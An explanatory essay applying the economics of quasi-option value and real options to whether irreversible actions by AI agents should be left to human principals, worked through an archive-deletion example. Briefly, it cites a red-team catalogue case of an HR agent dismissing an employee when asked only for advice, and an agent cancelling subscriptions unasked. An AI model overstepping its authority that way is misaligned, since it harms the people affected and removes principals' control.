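# Quasi-option value as a reason to keep irreversible choices with a human principal

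## The decision: a well-informed AI, a human principal and an action that cannot be undone

Quasi-option value is a term from environmental economics for what a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible act until better information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in a 1974 paper, and Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2008), recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Nobody yet knew how much the standing forest was worth. Since the authorities could still allow logging later but could not restore the old trees once they were cut, waiting might be the better choice even if logging looked better at the time.

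Software agents built on language models now edit files, send messages, make payments and change databases, and some of those actions cannot be undone. One response is to leave the irreversible actions to a human and keep the AI system as an adviser. Quasi-option value appears to justify this, but whether it does depends on a hard case, in which the AI system knows more than the human when the choice is made.

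### Who decides, and who knows what

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone makes a decision, and who bears its consequences. The AI developer Anthropic uses the word in nearly the same sense in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. There, principals are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They include companies that build products on the model and the users of those products. If the model translates a conversation for a user, the other speaker is not a principal, though that person's interests still count. Anthropic does not require that a principal also bear the consequences. In the economic argument the principal must bear them, because the gains and losses being compared have to fall on the same party.

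An advisory AI reports and recommends to its principal, who decides, while an autonomous AI makes decisions its principal has delegated to it and acts on them without approval. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that helps with expense management and finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The agent is advisory if it only reports this, and autonomous if it also cancels the subscriptions without asking. Anthropic expects that the company would want a human to approve the cancellations, but acknowledges that agents are valuable precisely because they can work independently.

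Mistakes are also easier to undo when the AI advises than when it acts. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt*, a user can discard bad advice, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. A deleted record or a completed payment, however, stays as it is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts the actions of AI agents into twelve classes, accordingly rates recommending as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible.

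Advice can still lead to irreversible results. A recommendation to wire money is harmless until somebody wires it, but if a principal approves whatever appears on her screen, her approval adds only one click before the transfer. A system described as advisory may also act without approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a catalogue of failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that probes AI systems for weaknesses, which includes an HR agent that dismisses an employee when asked only for advice on managing underperformance.

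Private information is whatever one party knows and the other does not. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Rayco initially thinks high and low ability equally likely. An AI system that has gone through years of access logs is in Sally's position. But the principal may also have private information, for example that a lawsuit is coming or that a project everyone thinks has been abandoned is about to restart.

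In the economic sense used here, bias is a known difference between what the AI system wants and what the principal wants. ("Wants" is shorthand for whatever the system's training and instructions lead it to pursue.) Farrell and Rabin represent bias as a number, *b*. If Sally's true ability is *t*, she would most like Rayco to believe that it is *t* + *b*, and both sides know *b*. An AI system rated on how much storage space it frees would have a bias of this kind towards deleting things. Bias is different from factual error, since a system can have either without the other. It is also different from an unnoticed flaw in the system's aims, because a principal who knows *b* can allow for it.

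Economists call advice cheap talk when it binds nobody and affects payoffs only through what the listener does in response. It can still convey true information if the speaker's and listener's interests are similar enough.

Delegation means that the principal lets the better-informed party decide and act. A principal who follows all the advice she gets has in effect delegated too, as Farrell and Rabin observe of Rayco, although she can still stop following it.

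### Degrees of irreversibility

In the argument about waiting, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would require a sacrifice large enough to matter to the decision. This definition is narrower than the literal one, which doesn't help anyone choose between actions because it applies to all of them. For example, Sunstein describes a man who plays tennis for an afternoon when he could have worked. Even that is literally irreversible, because time runs one way and he can never get the afternoon back.

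Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may lie on a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. Owners can often return developed land to its earlier state if they spend enough, but no amount of money can reverse deaths from air pollution. Other effects can be partly reversed. The chapter on quasi-option value in the OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* mentions a secondary forest that grows where farmers once cleared a primary one. The new forest may look the same as the old one but have a different ecology. Ordinary business purchases are partly irreversible too. A firm that buys a van and changes its mind can sell it, but usually for much less than it paid, and it cannot recover the difference.

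Whether an action can be undone depends on time as well as money. Emissions of greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries are irreversible for anyone planning over decades. A service may keep deleted files for thirty days before erasing them, so a deletion is easy to reverse in the second week and impossible in the sixth. Even when a good copy survives, restoring it may erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). They had an agent edit test files, in some scenarios had another writer change the same file afterwards, and then tried three ways of recovering the original, for 48 observations in all. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later writer's additions. A text merge that used the saved copy removed the agent's edit and kept the later writer's work when the two were in separate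 paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. First, somebody must have recorded the prior state in full. Second, the principal (by which they mean whoever's access and recovery tools are under assessment) must already be able to write that state back without another person's intervention. Third, outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement and fail the other two. A public message fails the third, since its readers remember it after the author takes it down. Because of the second requirement, the same deletion can be reversible for a system administrator and irreversible for the clerk who made it.

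Whether a loss is reversible is a separate question from how large it is. A firm whose customer database goes down may lose a large sum in a day's trade but restore every record from a backup by evening. Sunstein's example of a small permanent loss is a wisdom tooth, for which nobody demands special precautions. American courts also separate the two questions when they decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting before the trial. On Sunstein's account, the harm must be both irreparable and serious. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an AI agent's action may do serious harm in the meantime even if someone can later compensate for its effects.

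In the economists' reading of irreversibility, an irreversible step gives up the possibility of acting on later information. Quasi-option value depends on this reading. Sunstein separates it from another that he also takes seriously, in which irreversibility simply multiplies the damage from a bad outcome. The size of the loss still matters in the economists' reading, because it helps determine how much the surrendered choice was worth.

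He adds that holding back can be irreversible too, which advocates of caution tend to overlook. A government that delays cutting emissions lets gases accumulate that it cannot remove, although cutting them early means investing in new plant, and it will not recover that money if warming turns out to be mild. Waiting is also irreversible, on a smaller scale, for anyone who keeps paying for something while making up their mind.

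### What counts as learning

"Learning" means getting information early enough to change a later decision. Information that arrives after an irreversible act comes too late to use. The OECD handbook treats learning as a third element, separate from uncertainty and irreversibility. According to the handbook, delay gains nothing where further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A month's delay that reveals no relevant fact only adds expense.

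In the handbook's forest model, a single decision-maker waits, learns what the forest is worth and then chooses. When an AI system and a human principal share the work, the one who learns something may not be the one who chooses. A sudden run of requests for old files may show up in a log that only the AI system reads. The company's lawyer may tell only the principal that a former client is about to sue. A regulator's public notice may reach both of them on the same morning. Either party can pass on what it learns, but a report from the AI system is then advice, and the principal can rely on it only as far as the system has reason to report honestly.

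### The archive example

In a small numerical example, an AI system that manages a company's storage proposes permanently deleting an old data archive. The company is the principal. Amounts are in thousands of euros, and keeping the archive for ever counts as 0. With probability 0.9 nobody will ever need the archive, and deleting it now saves 10. With probability 0.1 somebody will need it, and deleting it now loses 30, net of the savings on storage. In a month it will be clear whether anyone needs the archive, and the company can postpone the deletion until then at a cost of 1 for the extra storage.

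| | Nobody needs the archive (probability 0.9) | Somebody needs it (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −30 |
| Delete in a month | 9 | −31 |
| Keep for ever | 0 | 0 |

Waiting a month costs 1 in both columns. This is a storage fee the company cannot recover, so waiting is partly irreversible too. The table assumes that the news after a month is complete and certain, which real news seldom is, and it does not specify who receives that news.

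The example also assumes that deletion is final in every respect discussed above, with no backup anywhere and no outsider who holds a copy. If a backup survived for five weeks and the company could restore it without asking anyone, the problem would disappear. The company could delete the archive today, hear the news after a month and restore the archive if somebody needed it. The table would still look the same to anyone who had not asked about backups.

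The single scale is a different kind of simplification. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that they have lost something unique that no sum of money can match. If an archive held the only recordings of a dying language, the figure of −30 would misdescribe its loss, however carefully someone had calculated it.

### The question

The AI system, which produced the 0.9 estimate, has read the logs and the retention rules, and the people at the company have not. This is a reason to let it decide, just as people defer to surgeons and pilots who know more than they do. Asking for approval also takes time, which costs money. Anthropic wants its models to support human oversight, but it also warns that an unhelpful model is never automatically safe.

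One answer is that waiting has value. The AI system knows more than the company does today, but in a month more information will be available than the AI system has now, and a deletion made today could not be undone in response to it. Another answer is that the human should make the later decision, with the AI system as adviser. People who defend human control over irreversible actions easily confuse the two, treating a reason not to delete today as a reason to let a person decide next month.

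The value of waiting is a reason against deleting the archive now, whoever is in charge. An autonomous AI could wait out the month itself, see whether anyone needed the archive, and then delete it or keep it. It would get the whole benefit of the delay without a human deciding anything. Showing that the company should also make the later choice requires further premises about the two parties, for instance that the AI would not in fact wait, or that it would choose worse than the company once that information was available.

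## Quasi-option value: what waiting for information is worth

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an economist replaces each uncertain quantity with its expected value (the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely they are) and recommends the project if total benefits exceed total costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, thought this method was wrong for projects that damage the environment. They quoted Allen Kneese, who had reviewed studies of pollution damage and complained that they treated probabilities as certainties. Their own example was a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now or later but can never restore.

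An analyst who compares developing the land today with preserving it forever leaves out a third plan, which is to preserve it today and decide again when she knows more. The land will still be there if it turns out to be valuable as wilderness, and she can develop it a little late if it doesn't. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate the asymmetry between preserving and developing with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could supply a power station. Congress could open the park to energy production at any time by repealing a law, but it could not bring back Old Faithful after a power company had drawn off the hot water.

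The consequence is that someone who expects to learn more should commit less today. Henry named this the "irreversibility effect" in the title of his 1974 paper. In the 1980s, Michael Hanemann restated the model in notation that Fisher and Krutilla found more transparent, and worked out how quasi-option value (QOV) relates to the value of information.

### A model with two periods

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) sets out the argument for a single decision-maker. In period 1 she either takes an irreversible action (*x*₁ = 1) or holds back (*x*₁ = 0). If she holds back, she chooses again in period 2 (*x*₂ = 0 or 1). If she has already acted, *x*₂ must be 1. Between the periods she may learn θ, which stands for whatever determines how well the action turns out. Her payoff is *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, θ), and E means the expected value over θ.

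The value of holding back in period 1 depends on what she can do later and what she will know by then. If she will learn θ before choosing again, it is

*V*ˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[max{*u*₂(0, 0, θ), *u*₂(0, 1, θ)}].

If she can still act later but will learn nothing, it is

*V*ᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max{E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)], E[*u*₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

And if the choice is now or never, so that holding back means never acting, it is

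*V*ⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)].

The formulas for *V*ˡ(0) and *V*ᵖ(0) differ only in the order of "max" and E. With learning, she finds out which situation she is in before picking the better course for it, whereas without learning she has to pick one course for all situations and accept the average result.

Acting now is worth *V*(1) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)] in every case, because it leaves her no later choice that information could improve. The definitions follow by subtraction:

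- Net present value: NPV = *V*(1) − *V*ⁿ(0)
- Quasi-option value: QOV = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0)
- Simple option value: SOV = *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0)

QOV is the value of learning, given that she waits. SOV is the value to her of still being able to act later when she expects no new information.

The decision rule takes one more line of algebra. A decision-maker who expects to learn should act now only if *V*(1) is greater than *V*ˡ(0). Subtract *V*ⁿ(0) from both sides. The left side becomes NPV, and the right side becomes *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0), which is QOV + SOV. So she should act now only if

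NPV > QOV + SOV.

The conventional test is only whether NPV is greater than zero. It doesn't account for her option to act later or for what she would learn by then.

In one of Traeger's examples, an investor can pay 1 for a return of either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so the NPV of investing today is 1. If she waits, she discounts both the cost and the return by a factor β, which is less than 1. If she learns nothing while she waits, the postponed investment is worth β, so SOV is β and she would rather invest today. If she will know the return before she pays, she can skip the investment when it would return nothing, which adds a QOV of β/2. Waiting is then worth 1.5β, which is more than investing today is worth if β is above two thirds.

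### The archive example solved

For the archive, the action is deletion, θ is whether anyone needs the files, and period 2 begins in a month. The amounts are again in thousands of euros.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Delete now, *V*(1) | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 |
| Never delete, *V*ⁿ(0) | 0 |
| Wait a month, learn nothing, then choose, *V*ᵖ(0) | the larger of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 31 = 5 and 0 |
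| Wait a month, learn whether anyone needs it, then choose, *V*ˡ(0) | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 |

NPV is 6 − 0 = 6, so under a conventional analysis the company would delete the archive. SOV is 5 − 0 = 5, and QOV is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. Together they come to 8.1, so waiting is worth 2.1 more than deleting now, and the company should wait.

The 3.1 is the loss of 31 that the news saves the company if somebody needs the archive, multiplied by the 0.1 probability that somebody does. If nobody needs the archive, the news saves nothing, because the company deletes it in a month with or without the news.

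A manager who compared QOV alone with NPV would find 3.1 against 6 and wrongly delete the archive. If the company waits, it can still delete the archive in a month and collect 5. A month's delay without news therefore costs only 6 − 5 = 1, while the news is worth 3.1. Traeger's general rule is that waiting is certainly better if QOV alone exceeds NPV, but otherwise one has to work out SOV as well before acting.

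Waiting can be worthwhile even when the information it brings is imperfect. Suppose the company would learn of a need for the archive within the month only half the time, and deletes unless it hears of one. It then avoids the loss of 31 with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. QOV falls to 1.55, which still exceeds the delay's cost of 1. Waiting stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one need in three would come to light in time (1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.32). A company that proposes to wait should therefore have some idea of how it would hear from the people who need the files.

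### Why it is never negative

Suppose the decision-maker settles on a plan for period 2 without waiting for news, for instance to delete the archive whatever happens. If she then learns θ, she can always ignore it and carry out the plan, so learning cannot leave her worse off. In symbols, for every value of θ,

max{*u*₂(0, 0, θ), *u*₂(0, 1, θ)} ≥ *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)

whichever *x*₂ she had planned. Taking expected values of both sides keeps the inequality, and it holds for the better of her two plans as well as the worse. Hence *V*ˡ(0) ≥ *V*ᵖ(0), and QOV is at least zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, reach the same result through Jensen's inequality, a theorem which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. SOV is never negative either, because a person who may act later may also choose not to.

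The proof assumes that whoever chooses in period 2 uses the new information sensibly and wants what the principal wants. This assumption is harmless in a model with one decision-maker, but it needs justification when the model includes both an AI system and a human.

QOV can be zero. Graham-Tomasi's survey *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) finds that the prospect of better information matters only if some possible messages would be good news and others bad. If deleting the archive left the company 2 ahead even if somebody turned out to need it, the company would delete it in either case, and a month's inquiry would be worth nothing. The inquiry would also be worth nothing if the company had already decided to keep the archive whatever it learned.

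QOV doesn't require risk aversion, the preference for a safe amount over a gamble with the same average. Every figure in the archive example is an expected value, so a company that cared only about its average result would still value the month's news at 3.1. Fisher and Hanemann note that their model can measure benefits in utility instead of money, so it can also represent a risk-averse decision-maker, though her aversion would change the numbers.

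### A positive QOV does not by itself mean "wait"

QOV is the value of learning *given that* the decision-maker waits, and she may have good reason not to wait. Suppose a month's extra storage cost 4 instead of 1. Deleting in a month would then bring 6 if nobody needed the archive and lose 34 if somebody did. Waiting with learning would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and waiting without learning 5.4 − 3.4 = 2. QOV would be 3.4, slightly higher than before, because learning would avert a larger loss. Yet the company should delete today, because that is worth 6 and waiting with learning is worth only 5.4.

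The economist A. Myrick Freeman confused these two quantities in a 1984 article and concluded that QOV need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had taken it for the net benefit of waiting, *V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1), which can be negative. In Freeman's model, starting early brings a guaranteed benefit *B*. After that, development yields a gain with probability *p* and a loss *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting to learn avoids the loss but gives up *B*, so its net benefit is (1 − *p*)*L* − *B*. As long as later development looks worthwhile on average, QOV is (1 − *p*)*L*, which does not depend on *B* and cannot be negative.

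The archive example has the same structure. Deleting a month early saves 1 for certain, so *B* is 1, and the loss of 31 has a probability of 0.1. QOV is 3.1 and the net benefit of waiting is 2.1. If storage costs 4, QOV is 3.4 and the net benefit of waiting is −0.6.

The reply also corrects the idea that Arrow and Fisher had argued against irreversible actions as such. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, they wrote that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility reduces the benefits, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

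Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman on another point, that QOV is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an extra benefit of the forest or the archive to be estimated separately and added to the others. It can correct the choice of an analyst who has ignored the prospect of learning. Such an analyst compares 6 for deleting now with 5 for waiting, and deletes. A notional tax of 3.1 on deletion would lead him to the right choice, and so would a subsidy of 3.1 on waiting, which is how Fisher and Krutilla derive the concept. But if he has already counted on learning and valued waiting at 8.1, adding 3.1 counts the value of learning twice. The OECD handbook quotes Freeman and two co-authors to the effect that a decision-maker who knows how to plan for later information has no reason to calculate QOV, since she already has the answer.

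The tax and the value of learning are equal here because the company either deletes the whole archive or deletes nothing. If it could delete any fraction of it, the right tax would be an amount per file, and Graham-Tomasi shows that such a tax no longer equals a value of information.

Freeman's other objection, that sometimes only the irreversible action produces the information, was sound. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that their conclusions don't apply to such cases, though they think such cases are untypical of decisions about wild land. The archive example assumes that the news arrives after a month whether or not the company has deleted anything.

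### How it relates to the value of information

QOV differs from the value of information as decision theory defines it. The value of information is how much better off a person is when she can learn, given that she makes the best choice in period 1 both with and without that prospect. If the company could learn nothing, its best plan would be to delete today, which is worth 6. If it can learn, its best plan is to wait, which is worth 8.1. The value of information is therefore 2.1, less than the QOV of 3.1. QOV is larger because it measures what learning adds to waiting without news, a plan the company would not have chosen.

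Suppose a court has ordered the company to keep all its files for a month, and a consultant offers to find out in that time whether anyone needs the archive. The company would pay up to 3.1 for the report, because it would get 8.1 with it and 5 without it. Without the court order, the company could also turn the consultant down, delete the archive today and get 6, so it would pay at most 2.1. When Fisher and Hanemann consider asking planners directly what QOV is worth to them, their question resembles the first case. The planner would name a price for information on the assumption that she has not already given up the choice.

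Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, calls option value "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information. The value of information is a floor here, though many readers would take it to be a ceiling. A ceiling would make the archive example impossible. Fisher and Krutilla credit Hanemann's 1982 working paper of the same title with showing that QOV is a value of information conditional on waiting. They then show that QOV is at least as large as the value of information in the whole problem, and Hanemann and Fisher repeat this in their joint 1989 paper.

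The value of information never exceeds QOV, as can be checked by comparing what the decision-maker would do in period 1 with and without the prospect of learning. If she would wait in either case, both measures are the difference in value between the same two plans, so they are equal. If she would act at once in either case, information is worth nothing to her, although QOV may well be positive (with storage at 4, it is 3.4). If she waits only because she expects to learn, as the company does when storage costs 1, the value of information is *V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1) and QOV is *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0). QOV is at least as large here because she would have acted at once without the prospect of learning, which means *V*(1) is at least as large as *V*ᵖ(0). There is no fourth case in this model, because expecting to learn can raise the value of waiting but doesn't change the value of acting, so it never turns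 a decision to wait into a decision to act.

The term "quasi-option value" (QOV) is used for more than one quantity. The OECD handbook defines it as the expected value of waiting with learning minus the value of the better of two immediate commitments, to act now or never to act. For the archive, that gives 8.1 − 6 = 2.1, which in this example equals the Dixit–Pindyck measure from the study of business investment. A published QOV may therefore be either quantity, and readers can tell which only from the calculation behind it.

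### The older "option value"

Ten years before Arrow and Fisher, Burton Weisbrod had used the term "option value" for something else. He meant the amount, above their expected benefit, that people would pay to keep a good available when they were not sure they would ever want it. Suppose a hiker has an even chance of wanting to visit a forest next year, and a visit would be worth 100 to her beyond what it costs. Her expected benefit is 50. If she would pay 60 today to be certain that the forest stays open, the extra 10 is option value in Weisbrod's sense.

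The additional 10 comes from her dislike of risk and does not depend on her learning anything or changing a decision in response. Later work identified option value with this kind of risk premium and found that it can be negative. Fisher and Krutilla explain that preserving a valley also carries risks, such as floods or power failures without the dam, which a risk-averse person could pay to avoid. QOV, by contrast, does not require risk aversion and cannot be negative. Anyone who defends human control by appealing to the "option value" of waiting needs to specify which of the two they mean, because evidence that people dislike risk supports only Weisbrod's.

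### How large it is in practice

Fisher and Hanemann worked out one case in dollars. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of maize in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, and a successful hybrid would have spared farmers from replanting every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the tract where it grew would bring any such benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing the tract would pay, with a maximum of $7 billion. On these assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation.

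QOV came to $0.328 billion. Development should therefore go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. An analyst who ignored learning would have approved it for any excess. The calculation shows that QOV can be substantial even when the odds favour development by about four to one. It is weak evidence about actual land, because the probabilities were assumptions and Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical.

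Estimates from real decisions are scarce, and those in the OECD handbook differ on how much quasi-option value matters. Erwin Bulte and colleagues studied the conversion of tropical forest in Costa Rica and found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Jay Corrigan and colleagues asked people what they would pay for cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, and what compensation they would implicitly need to commit now instead of a year later, when they would know more. That compensation was more than 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay, though the sample was only 158 people.

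## Real options: how much better than break-even an irreversible act must be

Economists who study business investment developed their own method, real options analysis, for deciding when to take an irreversible step. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if demand falls, so it also must choose between acting now and waiting to learn more. Real options analysis treats the chance to act as if it were a financial contract. Economists use it to calculate how far the benefits of an irreversible act must exceed its costs before it is right to act at once.

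A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes an investment opportunity in the same terms, with a firm that may pay for a factory whose future value is uncertain. Once the firm invests, it has "killed" the option because it can no longer decline, so the value of the lost option is part of the factory's cost.

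In his example, a factory costs 800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to 150 or 50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the factory is worth 1,100, so its NPV is 300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth 386 today. To build now, the firm would pay 800 and give up 386, a total of 1,186 for something worth 1,100. It should build now only if the factory costs less than 642, that is, if the factory is worth more than about 1.7 times its cost.

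The gap can be much wider. In the archive example, the ordinary test favours deletion whenever the probability that somebody needs the files is below 25 per cent. A company that can find out by waiting a month whether anybody needs them should delete today only if that probability is below 1 in 31, or about 3 per cent. At that probability, the expected saving is ten times the expected loss.

### The Dixit–Pindyck value

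Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this approach to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their option value (DPOV) is the best payoff when one may act now or later, with learning, minus the best payoff when one must act now or never:

DPOV = max{*V*(1), *V*ˡ(0)} − max{*V*(1), *V*ⁿ(0)}.

For the archive, this is 8.1 − 6 = 2.1. Quasi-option value is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1, because it subtracts the value of waiting without news (5) instead of the value of deleting today (6). The difference of 1 is the value lost by delaying a month.

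In 2000 Anthony Fisher argued that the two values were equivalent, which would have let environmental economists use results from option pricing. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that his argument relied partly on a faulty inequality and that the values are equal only in special cases. Fisher conceded this the same year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). Mensink and Requate's formula adds a "pure postponement value" to QOV, which is the gain or loss from postponing the project without learning anything. For the archive, the pure postponement value is 5 − 6 = −1.

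Their formula presupposes that waiting is best with learning and that acting is best when the choice is now or never. Traeger gives a relation that holds in every case:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [*V*ˡ(0) − *V*(1)]₋.

Here [*x*]₊ is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise, and [*x*]₋ is *x* if *x* is negative and zero otherwise. For the archive, the formula gives 3.1 + 5 − 6 − 0 = 2.1. If a month's storage costs 4, the result is 3.4 + 2 − 6 + 0.6 = 0. The last term keeps the result from falling below zero, since a company with the right to wait doesn't have to wait.

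The Dixit–Pindyck value can also be the larger of the two. Suppose a contractor charges 3 to delete the archive today but will do it for free next month. Deleting today is then worth 3, while the two plans that involve waiting are still worth 5 and 8.1. QOV remains 3.1, but the Dixit–Pindyck value rises to 5.1. The company would gain 2 of that by waiting even if it learned nothing.

*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* cites cases like this one against Hanemann's claim that QOV is at least as large as the value of information. Its argument equates his value of information with the Dixit–Pindyck value. If a person who will learn nothing may still postpone, as in the previous section, the value of information here is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1, and Hanemann's claim holds in this case.

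The Dixit–Pindyck value gives the simpler decision rule, which is that one should wait if it is positive and apply the ordinary NPV test if it is zero. Traeger recommends using QOV together with SOV to also see why waiting is worthwhile. An argument for delay based on what the principal will learn needs QOV, because the Dixit–Pindyck value combines learning with every other reason to wait.

### Only avoidable losses count

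According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, article 1983), an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For the archive, the cost of delay is 1, which is less than 0.1 × 31 = 3.1, so the rule favors waiting.

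Economists call this the bad news principle. Good news gives no reason to wait, because an investor who has already committed benefits from it too. Suppose that, if nobody needed the archive, deleting it saved 1,000 today or 999 in a month. The NPV of deleting now would be 897 and waiting would be worth 899.1, so the advantage of waiting would still be 2.1. Bernanke therefore calls net present value an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments. A project with a small positive NPV may deserve immediate approval while one with a huge NPV should wait. The upside matters only if it changes the cost of delay, as it often does in practice, because delaying a very profitable factory by a month means losing a month of large profits.

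Bernanke also proves that if bad outcomes become more likely or worse while the cost of waiting stays the same, even an investor who likes risk has more reason to wait.

In the archive example QOV equals the avoided loss, 3.1, only because the company would delete the archive if it heard nothing. If the probability of a need were 0.3, a company without news would keep the files, since deleting them in a month would lose 3 on average. News would then be valuable because it might permit a deletion, and QOV would be 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* expresses QOV as the smaller of a call and a put. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays when values fall. With a probability of 0.1 the call is worth 8.1 and the put 3.1, and with 0.3 they are worth 6.3 and 9.3. Bernanke's comparison uses the put in both cases, because it only compares acting now with waiting.

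There is some evidence that people follow the principle. The options model predicts that investors attend to the bad outcome and ignore the good one. In experiments reported in *Investment under Uncertainty*, List and Haigh (2010) found that students and professional traders behaved broadly in line with the model.

### A threshold for values that keep changing

In the archive example, a single piece of news resolves all the uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose value keeps changing unpredictably. Their 1982 working paper opens with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The government knows what the canal would be worth if built today, but not if built next year.

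Let the project's present value be *V* and its fixed cost *I*. *V* changes by random percentages, with an average growth rate of α a year and a standard deviation of σ. The investor discounts the future at a rate *r*, which must be higher than α, or she would do best to wait for ever. She plans to act when *V* first reaches some trigger level *C*, which gives her a profit of *C* − *I*. If she sets the trigger higher, she earns more when she acts, but she has to wait longer and may never act.

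McDonald and Siegel (1982) show that a payment of 1 on the day *V* reaches *C* is worth (*V*/*C*)^β today, where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − *r* = 0.

The whole opportunity is therefore worth (*C* − *I*)(*V*/*C*)^β. Setting the derivative with respect to *C* equal to zero gives *C* = β(*C* − *I*), and so the best trigger is

*C* = β/(β − 1) × *I*.

With no expected growth (α = 0) and a discount rate of 4 per cent, the multiple of cost depends on σ as follows.

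| σ | β | Value at which to act, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 3.73 |

McDonald and Siegel put the annual standard deviation of stock-market returns at 0.2, so a project need not be unusually risky for the multiple to reach 2.

The multiple falls when there is more to lose by waiting. If the project's value tends to shrink by 5 per cent a year, the multiple at σ = 0.2 drops from 2 to 1.33. A risk that the opportunity will suddenly disappear has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so an 8 per cent annual chance of losing it reduces the multiple to 1.5.

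These figures are for a case where the right to act never expires and the investor can observe the value for free, so they are not a general safety margin. For example, deleting the archive today has an expected saving of 9 and an expected loss of 3. A manager who required every irreversible action to have an expected benefit of at least twice its expected loss would wrongly approve the deletion.

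### Paying to undo

McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting would have no value if an investor could always recover the full cost of a project. If an action can be undone at a price, the calculation can include that price directly.

Suppose a recovery firm offers to restore the deleted archive after a month for a fee of *k*. If somebody needs the files, the company has saved 1 in storage and pays *k*, so its payoff is 1 − *k* instead of −30. Deleting today is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − *k*), or 9.1 − 0.1*k*. Waiting is worth 8.1, so the company should delete today if the fee is below 10 and wait if it is higher. If the fee is above 31, the offer is useless because the company would rather bear the loss.

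The right to restore is itself an option with a price. With a fee of 5, deleting today is worth 8.6. A company that would delete today anyway would pay up to 2.6 in advance for the right, but one that could wait instead would pay at most 0.5.

A fee for undoing a choice also changes how much people find out before they make it. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, model a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. She can pay for information before she buys, and can later exchange the new product for the familiar one for a fee. The right to exchange leads her to do less research. When the fee is low she also decides sooner, and when it is high she leans towards the familiar product. Doing less research is sensible if the fee covers all the harm from a wrong choice, but she has done too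 little if some harm remains after the exchange.

The buyer in this model learns more from using the new product than from reading reviews, so a trial she can reverse cheaply may be better than waiting.

### When the option view fails

An option to wait has value only to someone who can wait. Pindyck mentions two kinds of firm that may be unable to wait, one whose competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and one whose patent or mineral lease is about to expire. If such a firm cannot wait at all, it must invest now or never, and the ordinary NPV test is correct.

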